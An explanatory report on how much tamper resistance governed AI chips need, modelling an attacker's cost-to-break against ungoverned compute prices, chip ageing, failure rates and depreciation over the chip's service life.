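# Setting tamper resistance for governed AI chips when the attacker's alternatives change over the chip's life

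## What is a governed AI chip, and why must its protection be chosen years ahead?

An AI chip is a processor built for the repetitive arithmetic that trains and runs large AI models. Data centres install them by the thousand. A governed AI chip also carries mechanisms that report on, limit or block its use under set rules. The rules might come from a government that wants to keep its exports out of certain countries, or from a treaty whose members want to check one another's training runs. Most thinking about governed chips so far has come out of US export controls, which since 2022 have restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. Smugglers evade those controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

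A governed AI chip has controls built into the hardware that enforce a rule on its use. The person the rule is meant to restrain may end up with the chip and have years to work on defeating those controls. Tamper resistance is how hard that would be, and designers have to settle much of it before the first chip leaves the factory.

Some of the technology already exists in other products. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives two examples: the iPhone, where on-chip mechanisms keep out unauthorised applications, and Google's data centres, where the company checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips. The report adds that commercial versions rarely have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical possession of the device.

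### Operating licences and location checks

An operating licence is a time-limited cryptographic permission without which the chip stops or slows down. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed public design. It scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, and each one controls a piece of logic the chip needs to work. Every block has a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a single-use random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs the number with a private key kept elsewhere and returns the result as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the silicon. If the signature is genuine, the block raises its allowance by a set amount, then lowers it by one with each operation. The logic halts when the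 allowance reaches zero.

An old licence cannot be reused because the next random number will differ, and the chip holds no secret worth stealing because its key is public. Petrie makes the chip stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a gentler scheme from the RAND Corporation, in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance.

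To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own unique private key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be, and using several servers narrows the region. This can show that a chip is not in China without revealing which building it is in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the ways to cheat. Slowing the replies gains little, since a regulator can assume the worst about any chip it cannot locate. Speeding them up is more worrying, because the distance estimates are based on ordinary internet routes and a private fibre line can be faster. The holder can also read out the chip's private key and load it into a second chip, which then answers from the permitted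 country. The location check therefore depends on a secret stored inside the chip, whereas Petrie's main licence design does not.

The two mechanisms fit together, since an authoriser can withhold the next licence from a chip that fails its location check.

### What tampering gains and what it costs

A holder who defeats the licence can run any workload for the rest of the chip's working life. Defeating the location check lets the holder run the chip in a forbidden country for as long as the records wrongly show it somewhere else. Either way, the attacker gains ungoverned compute, meaning computing power they can use free of the rules.

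How much of it the attacker wants matters a great deal. As Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe, stealing data may take a single compromised device, while getting round a licensing scheme might mean modifying thousands or millions. The useful measure is therefore a cost per chip. Call it the cost-to-break, k:

k = F/N + c

Here F is the one-off cost of research, which covers reverse-engineering the design, finding a flaw and building the tools to exploit it. N is the number of chips the attacker unlocks, and c is the cost per chip, which covers labour, machine time and any chips ruined along the way.

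Petrie's main adversary is a clandestine project with a billion dollars and considerable hardware expertise, facing a design meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Suppose the whole billion went on research and the work on each chip cost nothing. Spread over 10,000 chips, k is $100,000. Over 100,000 chips it is $10,000, and over a million it is $1,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts the price of an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at $30,000. The same research bill is therefore prohibitive if the project obtains 10,000 chips, but very small per chip if it obtains a million.

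The per-chip cost is not spread across more chips in this way, which is the argument for Petrie's thousands of blocks. An attacker would have to disable most of them, on every chip, without damaging the logic packed in beside them. If an attack destroys one chip for each chip it frees, that alone adds $30,000 to c at the price above. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a follow-up paper from CNAS, argues that protective enclosures can deter attackers without being tamper-proof if opening them is expensive enough or risks destroying the chip.

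Other attacks bypass the enclosure. A stolen authorisation key or a flaw in the firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) may be very expensive to obtain but costs almost nothing to apply, so c is near zero however good the enclosure is. Petrie's remedy for key theft is to give different batches of chips different keys, which caps N.

All these figures are illustrative. Ansari cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and without a prototype any value of k is an engineer's guess. The effect of location checks is nearly as uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Tavenner interviewed, expects them to raise smugglers' costs and deter some smuggling, but calls the exact amount unknowable.

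### Secure enough, and against whom

Petrie and Aarne ask for a system secure enough that circumvention costs more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances. The chip does not have to be impossible to break. How much breaking it is worth depends on what else the attacker could do with the money. Someone who wants compute can buy domestic chips, smuggle in ungoverned ones, rent capacity abroad or make do with older chips. Protection is sufficient against this attacker once obtaining and breaking a governed chip costs more than the cheapest of these alternatives. More protection adds nothing against an attacker who only wants cheap compute, because that attacker would already choose one of the alternatives.

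Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. The first is commercial firms trying to escape fees or reporting duties. They mostly attack logic: they alter firmware where the boot checks are weak, disguise workloads, and exploit mistakes in the code that validates licences. The second is well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions. They can read secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturb its voltage to corrupt a licence check, but only selectively. The third is states, whose laboratories can strip a chip's packaging, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari argues that protection must make evasion more expensive than compliance for the first two tiers, while against states it must leave evidence that inspectors can later detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly relies more on catching violations than on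 making them impossible.

For a firm that could have a licence but resents the terms, whether tampering costs more than compliance is the same test as whether it costs more than the next-best source of compute. The tests differ for a buyer under an export ban, who has no lawful way to get the compute, so only the price elsewhere matters.

Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend substantial sums but still hope not to be caught. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. This division exposes a gap in Ansari's standard for states, because evidence of tampering deters only someone who fears discovery and lets inspectors in. A government that has left a treaty does neither, and the operator of a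 data centre full of smuggled chips is unlikely to allow an audit. In those cases, deterrence has to depend entirely on making tampering expensive.

Ansari thinks cost would keep physical attacks from scaling, because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state, and worries more about a backdoor inserted at the factory. Petrie and Aarne are less confident. They describe a state in open breach that assigns thousands of experts to find flaws and then systematically disables the protection chip by chip. Neither side estimates what this would cost, and the answer may depend on what other hardware the attacker can get. A cost per chip that is unreasonable when equivalent hardware is easy to buy might be reasonable when none is available.

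### From design to retirement

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari, citing the same research, reports a further 4 years for sufficiently wide deployment. The table counts from January 2027 and adds five years of service after deployment, the period Petrie assumes when sizing his licence circuits.

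| Milestone | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Design work begins | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Development ends, first chips enter service (CNAS) | July 2028 | January 2031 |
| First chips reach five years of service | July 2033 | January 2036 |
| Wide deployment (Ansari) | July 2032 | January 2035 |
| Chips installed at that point reach five years | July 2037 | January 2040 |

The dates are somewhat optimistic because they allow no time between finishing the design and filling data centres. The last row is pessimistic in another way, because a designer could strengthen the protection in a later generation, so chips sold in 2035 need not use a 2027 design. But even the first chips made in the slow case face attackers until 2036, nine years after engineers began designing their defences.

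Newer estimates are not much shorter. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated that changing all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. They added 2.7 to 3.9 years, from work by the research institute Epoch AI, for a new generation to make older chips useless for frontier AI development. Counted from January 2027, the total of 3.7 to 7.9 years ends between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Owners may keep running the older chips for less demanding work after that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 1 to 5 years for tamper-proof chips and 1 to 3 for secure chip identities. Ansari was still using the 2024 figures in April 2026.

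Waiting for a better design has a drawback, because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, manufacturers are making more and more chips without governance mechanisms, and these chips are harder to govern afterwards. They favour approaches that can be retrofitted. CNAS proposed starting with firmware licences on exported chips, then introducing hardware that shows when it has been tampered with, and making later generations fully tamper-proof.

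### What silicon fixes and what an update can change

These parts of a chip's protection are fixed when it is manufactured: the number and position of security blocks, the wired-in public keys, the cryptographic circuits, the random number generators, any voltage-glitch detectors, and a chip-level enclosure. Ansari notes that if researchers break a cryptographic method built into hardware, the fix is new hardware.

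Some designs assume a particular lifetime for the chip. One of Petrie's variants replaces the random number generator with a counter that burns a one-way fuse for each licence, and 2,000 fuses cover daily licences for about five years. Another variant uses no cryptography, and its protection weakens over the chip's life on a schedule the designer chooses at the start. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits, shared in advance with the authoriser, and every monthly licence must reveal 50 of them. Allowing for some extra renewals, about 100 licences over five years would expose up to half the bits. An attacker who had recorded all those licences would then know about 25 of any 50 bits requested and have to guess the rest, which have roughly 33 million possible combinations. Trying them all at one guess a second would take about a year.

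A chip's firmware can change after sale, as can its licence terms, the rules it enforces and the servers that check its location. If the licence needs renewal, the chip's owner can be made to install security patches. But updates depend on the hardware for their security. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone replaces the firmware and then disrupts the voltage at the instant the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the chip accepts a forgery. No patch can add a glitch detector to a chip that shipped without one. Technicians can replace some other hardware, such as network cards and server management modules, but an attacker may also find these parts easier to detach.

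Mistakes in the fixed part are expensive to correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that on-chip mechanisms will probably have irreparable flaws that let users circumvent them, unless there is a major effort that could extend to replacing millions of insecure chips. At the paper's price of $30,000 per chip, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Legislation currently favours the part of a chip's protection that can be changed later. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are, was under negotiation in November 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a deadline of one year after enactment and a requirement to use techniques already "feasible and appropriate" on that date. A silicon redesign cannot meet such a deadline, but software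 location checks might. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judges them feasible and relatively cheap in the near future. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's own staff told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

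Proposals for the fixed part contain little about how the benchmark moves. Petrie specifies an attacker's budget, and Petrie and Aarne specify a balance of costs and benefits, but neither work sets a level of protection that varies with the year. Ansari comes closest, discussing how concentrated advanced chipmaking is today and how China's investment may erode that concentration. Ansari treats the erosion as a deadline after which the producing countries can no longer insist on governed chips. The erosion would also make ungoverned chips easier to buy, and so lower the cost-to-break at which an attacker stops bothering with governed ones.

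## How does the protection a chip needs change as it ages?

At any point in a governed chip's life, a short calculation puts a dollar figure on the attacker's choice between breaking the chip and getting compute elsewhere.

In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) asked how secure a widely sold computer system must be to make breaking into it unprofitable. They measured security by the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw, which must exceed the thief's gain. For a governed AI chip, the gain is compute, valued at what the attacker would otherwise have paid for the same amount.

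### The attacker's comparison

Remaining compute, Q(t), is the work a chip can do between time t and the end of its service life. Its unit here is the chip-year, the work one such chip does in a year of constant use. A chip that lasts five years has a Q of 5 when new and 3 after two years. The alternative cost, a(t), is the price of one chip-year of ungoverned compute by the cheapest route that can supply the amount the attacker wants. An unlocked chip saves its holder Q(t) × a(t).

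To get that saving the attacker has to bear the chip cost, g(t), and the cost-to-break, k. Tampering is the cheaper choice when

g(t) + k < a(t)Q(t)

Subtracting g(t) from both sides leaves k alone on the left. What remains on the right is the required resistance, the cost-to-break at which tampering stops being cheaper than the alternative:

R(t) = a(t)Q(t) − g(t)

If k is above R(t), the attacker does better getting compute elsewhere. R(t) is negative when the governed chip costs more than equivalent ungoverned compute, and then nobody would buy one to break it even if unlocking were free.

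The chip cost depends on who holds the chip. For someone who has yet to buy one, it is the purchase price. For a firm that already owns the chip and uses it lawfully, it is the resale value and lawful use the firm would give up. For a holder whose operating licence has permanently lapsed and who cannot sell a locked chip, it is close to zero, and R(t) rises to the full value of the remaining compute. Switching chips off therefore gives their holders more reason to break them. If the alternative is rented compute, whose price includes power, g(t) should include the governed chip's power bill so that electricity is counted on both sides.

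Attempts can fail. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and suppose that a failure ruins the chip. The attacker then pays for the chip and the work every time but gets the compute only a fraction s of the time:

R(t) = s·a(t)Q(t) − g(t)

Here k means the cost of one attempt. The earlier formula for k included ruined chips in the per-chip cost c, so anyone who uses s has to remove them from c to avoid counting them twice. Changes in s can have a large effect on R. If a chip's remaining compute is worth $40,000 and the chip costs $25,000, an attack that always works gives an R of $15,000. A failure rate of one in five cuts that to $7,000. If more than three attempts in eight fail, R is below zero and the attacker loses money even if k is zero. Petrie's scattered security blocks would work largely through their effect on s.

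Schechter and Smith also subtract the expected punishment. If a firm faces a 5% chance of a $100,000 penalty for each chip it breaks, each chip needs $5,000 less protection to deter it. There is no such reduction for a government that does not care who finds out. The examples below set s to 1 and leave penalties out.

Newer chips do more work for each dollar, which lowers a(t). This progress reduces an old chip's Q(t) only if the chip is no longer worth its electricity and is retired early. Suppose progress halves the price of a chip-year over two years. The old chip still performs as many operations per second as it did when new, so its Q falls only with age, from 5 to 3, and its remaining compute is worth half of three-fifths, or 30%, of its original value. An analyst can easily make the mistake of also halving Q because the chip is now "half as good", which counts the same progress twice,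 gives 15%, and leads to too little protection.

### When the need grows with age

The simplest case leaves out the chip cost. It fits the holder of a locked chip that nobody will buy. Let the service life be five years, with Q falling in a straight line to zero, and let the alternative cost grow at a steady continuous rate r. Then

R(t) = a(0)Q(0) · e^(rt) · (1 − t/5)

A rising price raises R, while the shrinking Q lowers it. On day one the chip is losing its remaining compute at a rate of one-fifth a year, so R rises at first only if r is greater than 1/5, which means the alternative cost grows by more than about 22% a year. If that cost grows more slowly, stays flat or falls, the chip needs the most protection on the day it enters service.

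R eventually falls even when the alternative cost grows fast, because the chip loses a larger share of its remaining compute each year. A chip with four years left loses a quarter of its remaining compute in the next year, and a chip with two years left loses half. R peaks when the alternative cost is growing at the same proportional rate as the remaining compute is shrinking, at t = 5 − 1/r. If the alternative cost grows by 40% a year, r is about 0.34, and R peaks near the end of year two at only 18% above its day-one value. The alternative cost would have to double every year to produce a much higher peak, about 3.4 times the day-one value, some three and a half years in.

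R rises only if the cost of the attacker's alternative grows fast enough, and the growth required depends on how long chips last. It is about 40% a year for a three-year service life and 13% a year for an eight-year one.

The open-market price of compute has mostly fallen. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, which makes a given amount of compute about a third cheaper annually. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An attacker under export controls may pay quite different prices, but if those prices followed the same trend, a chip would need the most protection at the start of its life.

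### An example in dollars

Most attackers have to pay for the chip, which makes R more sensitive to prices. In an invented example, an ungoverned chip equivalent to the governed one costs $40,000 on day one, or $8,000 per chip-year over five years. The governed chip costs $25,000 because buyers dislike its restrictions, and it loses value in a straight line over the same five years. R therefore starts at $15,000. The table shows how R changes under four paths for the alternative cost.

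| Time in service | Constant | Falls 30% a year | Rises 40% a year | Triples at the end of year one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 year | $12,000 | $2,400 | $24,800 | $76,000 |
| 2 years | $9,000 | −$3,200 | $32,000 | $57,000 |
| 3 years | $6,000 | −$4,500 | $33,900 | $38,000 |
| 4 years | $3,000 | −$3,100 | $25,700 | $19,000 |

When the alternative gets 30% cheaper each year, the required resistance, R, falls almost to zero within twelve months and reaches zero after about sixteen. When the alternative gets 40% more expensive each year, R peaks near $34,000 late in year three, more than double its starting level. The same growth rate raised R by only 18% when the chip cost was zero. R rises more when the chip has a cost because the attacker's saving grows while the price of an ageing governed chip keeps falling.

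R is the difference between two large numbers, so modest price changes move it a lot. On day one, a 10% increase in the alternative cost adds $4,000 to an R of $15,000, an increase of 27%. The subtraction also magnifies uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the yearly gain in performance per dollar runs from 36% to 66%. In this example, the lower figure gives an R of about $3,500 after one year, and the upper figure gives one below zero.

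The last column has the highest peak by a wide margin. A tripling is plausible because a(t) is the price of the cheapest workable route, and it jumps when that route closes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) called cloud access to high-end chips "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers, while Congress was considering a bill on remote access. A rule that shut off rented compute overnight would leave those buyers facing the price of the next-cheapest route. Closing a route that was not the cheapest would not change a(t).

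The date of a closure matters nearly as much as its size. The same tripling at the end of year four would raise R only to $19,000, because the chip would have just one year of service left. A designer is therefore most exposed to closures in the first two or three years of service, and past prices may not predict them.

A falling alternative cost makes the designer's job easier, since protection that is adequate at launch stays adequate, but it also makes the rules the chip enforces less effective. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of efforts to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, models actors who weigh a capability's value against the cost of acquiring it. As that cost falls, more of them have reason to acquire it, and controls weaken even if policy stays the same. A low R can therefore mean that attackers no longer need the governed chip.

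### When the chip's own price moves too

In the example, the alternative cost changes while the governed chip depreciates on schedule, but real chips depreciate less predictably. In *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 정 (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 rose 22% in a single month, from $2.69 to $3.28. The H100 came out in 2022, so under an ordinary depreciation model its rent would have been falling. Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips had turned back to the old one.

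By late November the H100's rent was up almost 60% in a year, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), even though Nvidia's share price had dropped by nearly half since October. The newspaper mentions tight credit as one possible explanation for the higher rents. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden glut. The open-market price of compute can evidently rise faster than the 22% threshold for a year, and then perhaps reverse within weeks.

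A general shortage of this kind also makes governed chips more valuable, because lawful users bid for them. If both prices in the example rise by 60% over the first year, R at the end of that year is $19,200, compared with $31,200 if only the alternative cost rises. A general decline likewise lowers both prices. If they fall by 30% a year on top of the chip's ageing, R is $8,400 after one year and $4,400 after two, and it never goes negative.

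The effect of a price change on R depends on whether it reaches everyone or only the attacker. A worldwide shortage raises a(t) and g(t) together, and R rises roughly in proportion. A rule that shuts one country's buyers out of foreign data centres raises a(t) for them but has little effect on the price of a governed chip elsewhere, and could even lower it slightly by removing some demand. Closures aimed at the attacker therefore require more tamper resistance than equally large price rises across the whole market. The governments that want governed chips are also the ones imposing these closures, so their own policies increase the protection the chips need.

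### Large fleets

R(t) is a figure per chip, but the attacker pays the research bill, F, only once. With N chips unlocked at a cost of c each, tampering pays when

F < N × (R(t) − c)

If Petrie's billion-dollar project spends all its money on research, it breaks even at about 67,000 chips with the day-one R of $15,000. It needs 29,000 chips at the $34,000 peak and only 13,000 at the $76,000 peak. Protection that was ample for a fleet of 20,000 chips at launch would therefore fail after the closure in the last column, even though neither the chips nor the attacker's skill had changed.

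If c alone is above R(t), the attack isn't worthwhile for a fleet of any size. A designer who expects to sell millions of chips therefore gains more from making each chip laborious or risky to open than from making the first break expensive. A designer of a few thousand chips can rely more on F. If the research has a one-in-two chance of finding nothing, the attacker needs twice as many chips to justify the same research spending.

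N can include chips owned by many organisations. Schechter and Smith point out that a thief judges an exploit by what it could yield across every installation of the same system, so an owner is not safe just because breaking in would cost more than its own assets are worth. Suppose 20 firms hold 5,000 governed chips each. If one firm paid for $1 billion of research alone, it would spend $200,000 per chip, which is prohibitive on every path in the table. Someone who did the research and sold the method to all 20 firms would need to recover only $10,000 per chip.

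Varying the design across chips counters this. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting key portions of a chip into reconfigurable logic, so that an attacker who undermines one design can reach only a fraction of all chips. Using four designs across those 100,000 chips would raise the research cost to $40,000 per chip, provided each design takes $1 billion to break. That is above the $34,000 peak but well short of $76,000. The gain is smaller if lessons from the first design make the second cheaper to break.

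Patching can also limit N. In Schechter and Smith's model of a thief who attacks one target after another, an exploit's value is inversely proportional to the chance that each use exposes it. If unlocking a chip carried a 1-in-10,000 risk of revealing the flaw, the attacker could expect to unlock about 10,000 chips before a patch arrived. This works for flaws that firmware can fix, in chips that still have to contact an authoriser. A chip whose licence check has been physically disabled never needs to contact anyone again, and its owner can disable the check in a private building, where the defender is unlikely to notice.

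### Slow breaks

Chips age while the attacker researches how to unlock them. If the cost of the attacker's alternative stays constant, a chip that takes two years to unlock yields $24,000 of compute instead of $40,000. An attacker who bought it new for $25,000 and left it idle has lost money even if the research was free. The attacker does better by waiting to buy chips until the method works. In the example, two-year-old governed chips cost $15,000, which is $9,000 less than the value of the compute they yield. But recovering a billion dollars then takes about 111,000 chips, compared with about 67,000 new chips on day one.

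Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026) reports that Microsoft's console resisted a full break for more than 12 years, which is an extreme case of delay. Few AI chips would still be useful by then, but console hackers have had far smaller budgets than a state would.

Delaying an attacker protects a chip less well when the attacker's alternative is becoming more expensive. If the price of that alternative grows 40% a year, the remaining compute in a two-year-old chip is worth $47,000, more than all the chip's compute was worth when new. An attacker who expects such a rise loses little by spending two years on the research needed to defeat the protection, and may stockpile governed chips in the meantime.

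Manufacturers can also undo the benefit of delay by selling the same design for years. If an attacker succeeds in year four, the first chips are nearly worn out, but those sold the previous month have almost five years of work left. The relevant Q is therefore that of the youngest chips the method works on. O'Gara and colleagues observe that attackers would have to start again if each new generation fixed the flaws of the last. Delay therefore helps much only if a new generation arrives before attackers break the old one.

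### Would a state care about the cost?

Schechter and Smith assume that thieves will not mount an attack they expect to lose money on, and contrast them with terrorists. A government differs from both because it does not need to make a profit and may want compute for its military or intelligence agencies whatever the price. That makes R(t) look like a poor standard for the most capable attacker. In *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, Herley argues that many technically possible attacks on ordinary internet users never happen because they cannot turn a profit at scale, but he accepts that defending against every attack is still appropriate in high-assurance settings.

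A chip may need more resistance when the attacker is a state. If a state would pay 50% more than the market price to control compute immediately, the day-one R in the example rises from $15,000 to $35,000. If no route can supply the quantity it wants, there is no market price to compare with, and the required resistance depends on what the compute is worth to that government, which outsiders can only guess. A state may also need to spend less on research. Petrie treats an openly hostile state as a separate and harder case than the billion-dollar project, since it may already have expertise, tooling and secret knowledge of cryptographic weaknesses.

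But some non-commercial motives make tampering less attractive. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that US policy meant to keep Chinese organisations on American-designed chips does not appear to be altering China's push to build its own. A government willing to pay more for independence is likely to prefer a domestic chip to a foreign one with a licence check inside. For such a buyer, the domestic alternative is effectively cheaper than its price suggests, so R is lower.

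States also have limited money, time and skilled people, and export controls on weapons technology have long relied on this. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1994) concedes that controls cannot completely block a determined government, but argues that they delay weapons programmes by making them more expensive and difficult. *Modeling Decisionmaking of Potential Proliferators as Part of Developing Counterproliferation Strategies* (Arquilla and Davis, 1993) models leaders seeking weapons of mass destruction as comparing the likely, best and worst outcomes of their options. The paper assumes that leaders behave this way and does not prove it. If they do, an attack that might ruin thousands of scarce chips would deter them more than its average cost suggests.

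Skilled labour may be the tightest limit. Suppose that freeing one chip takes a specialist a week with expensive laboratory equipment. Freeing a hundred thousand chips would take about 2,000 working years. A state with 1,000 such specialists would need two years, and by then the last chips would have lost two-fifths of their useful work. During that time, the specialists could do nothing for the country's own chip industry. More money would not help much in the short run, because training people takes years. Ansari's claim that chip-by-chip attacks do not scale even for states rests on this kind of calculation, though nobody has measured how long the work would take. The limit does not apply to attacks that use stolen signing keys or firmware flaws.

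## How long do governed chips and older ungoverned ones stay useful?

The examples so far assume a service life of five years for every chip. A longer life affects the required resistance, R, in two opposing ways. An attacker gets more work out of a governed chip by unlocking it, which raises R, but ungoverned chips already in circulation also remain a substitute for longer, which lowers R.

A chip's useful life can end in three ways. The chip can break, it can cost more to run than its output is worth, or it can still cover its running costs but be replaced because its owner would gain more by giving its space and power to a better chip. Few of the chips that researchers have tracked ended their useful lives by breaking, though breakage gets the most attention.

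### How often chips break

The most quoted failure figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, and faults in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, caused another 72. Together these 220 interruptions equal about 9 a year for every 100 chips. (The paper gives the share for faulty chips as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.)

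Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, complains that people repeat this as a 9% annual failure rate. Meta counted stopped jobs, not dead chips. Chips in a large training run work in step, so one fault halts them all, and many faults clear when an operator restarts the job, though how many is unclear. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a 256-chip study where it resolved 73%. The other failures needed a reset, a repair or a replacement, and a chip that needs only a reset is still usable.

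In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 chips. Meta's earlier Llama 3 run had 3.8, assuming eight chips per server. In the later job, memory faults were the most common cause, at 22.9% of interruptions, while faulty processors had fallen to 7.4%. On the same assumption, these two causes together stopped the job about 3 times a year per 100 chips, a third of the Llama 3 rate. Some of the improvement came from Meta aggressively isolating malfunctioning chips, so the chips themselves may not have improved as much as these rates suggest.

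Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a newer chip, the B200 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A cluster of 504 B200s had 17 failures in 55 days, 10 of which had error codes that pointed to the chips or the links between them. Those 10 amount to 13 a year per 100 chips, but Nvidia's recommended response to all 10 was a restart, reset or reboot. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job.

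Replacement counts are a better guide to how fast a stock of chips shrinks, but few exist. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced 4 of 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) in 895 days, or 0.36% a year, and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.82% a year. With only two H100 replacements, the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Delta's chips were also fairly lightly used, averaging 51% utilisation for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. Zeoli cites a more heavily used fleet at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where 27,756 older V100s ran at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them logged a double-bit error, a serious kind of memory fault.

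At the other extreme, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many cases needing vendor repair. This rate covers hardware failures in general, not just chip failures.

Older chips may fail faster than these studies suggest. A100s and H100s replace faulty rows of memory with spare rows, but they have a limited number of spares. On Delta, this repair failed for 8 of 24 uncorrectable memory errors on H100s and for none of 34 on A100s, which have less than half as much memory. Nobody has yet observed a fleet of H100s at eight years old.

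A loss rate of 1% a year fits the replacement data, and 5% is a cautious allowance for hard use and aging. At 5%, the average chip delivers 4.4 chip-years over a five-year life instead of 5. Breakage therefore reduces a new chip's remaining compute by only about an eighth, and by much less if the rate is 1%.

### When a working chip stops paying its way

Zeoli puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, of which $0.05 is power and the rest is mostly data centre space. The chip now rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, down from $4.10 when Amazon's cloud first offered it in 2020, which is a fall of about 18% a year. If the rent keeps falling at that rate, it will reach the running cost in another five to seven years, when the design is 11 to 13 years old.

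The H100 is further from that point, although its rent has moved erratically. It cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. One-year contracts fell to $1.70 by October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 for completed deals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. Even $2.74 is almost seven times the running cost.

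Resale prices would be more useful for estimating the chip cost, g(t), but public evidence on them is poor. Zeoli mentions a resale market but quotes no prices. Rents can be used to estimate a ceiling on them. An A100 rented out 70% of the time at $1.30 an hour, with rents falling 18% a year, would earn about $15,600 over the next five years after running costs. A buyer should pay well under that for the chip and its share of the server, since the income is uncertain and spread over five years.

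Company accounts contain another set of lifetimes, which investors have been disputing for a year. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the big cloud companies used to spread the cost of a server over three or four years and now use five or six. In early 2025 Amazon cut the figure for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry estimates that long lifetimes will understate the industry's costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He thinks two to three years is realistic, according to the National Law Review, which also reports Nvidia's reply that customers use four to six years because they find the chips last that long. One critic in Fortune (2025) suggests one or two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips annually.

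Cooper is not convinced that the companies are wrong. Firms with different replacement plans can reasonably choose different lifetimes, and a firm that chooses too long a lifetime eventually has to report a loss. Amazon did so when it took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it retired early. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, expects six-year lifetimes to shorten to about five years, but no further, because chips bought for training move on to less demanding work.

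Most of this dispute does not bear on tampering. Fortune (2026) describes the critics' test, under which a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers the purchase price, running costs and the cost of capital. An attacker who already holds a chip has no reason to count its purchase price when deciding whether to unlock it, so a chip that was a bad investment can still be worth unlocking. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, makes the converse point to investors, that an old chip which still works does not prove the spending was worthwhile.

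Actual retirement ages are therefore a better guide than accounting lives to how long governed chips will stay in use. Cloud companies withdrew Nvidia's K80 about seven years after launch, the V100 after eight and the P100 after nine. Individual chips were often younger when withdrawn, because the companies kept buying each model after its launch, but a designer who assumes a five-year life is probably underestimating.

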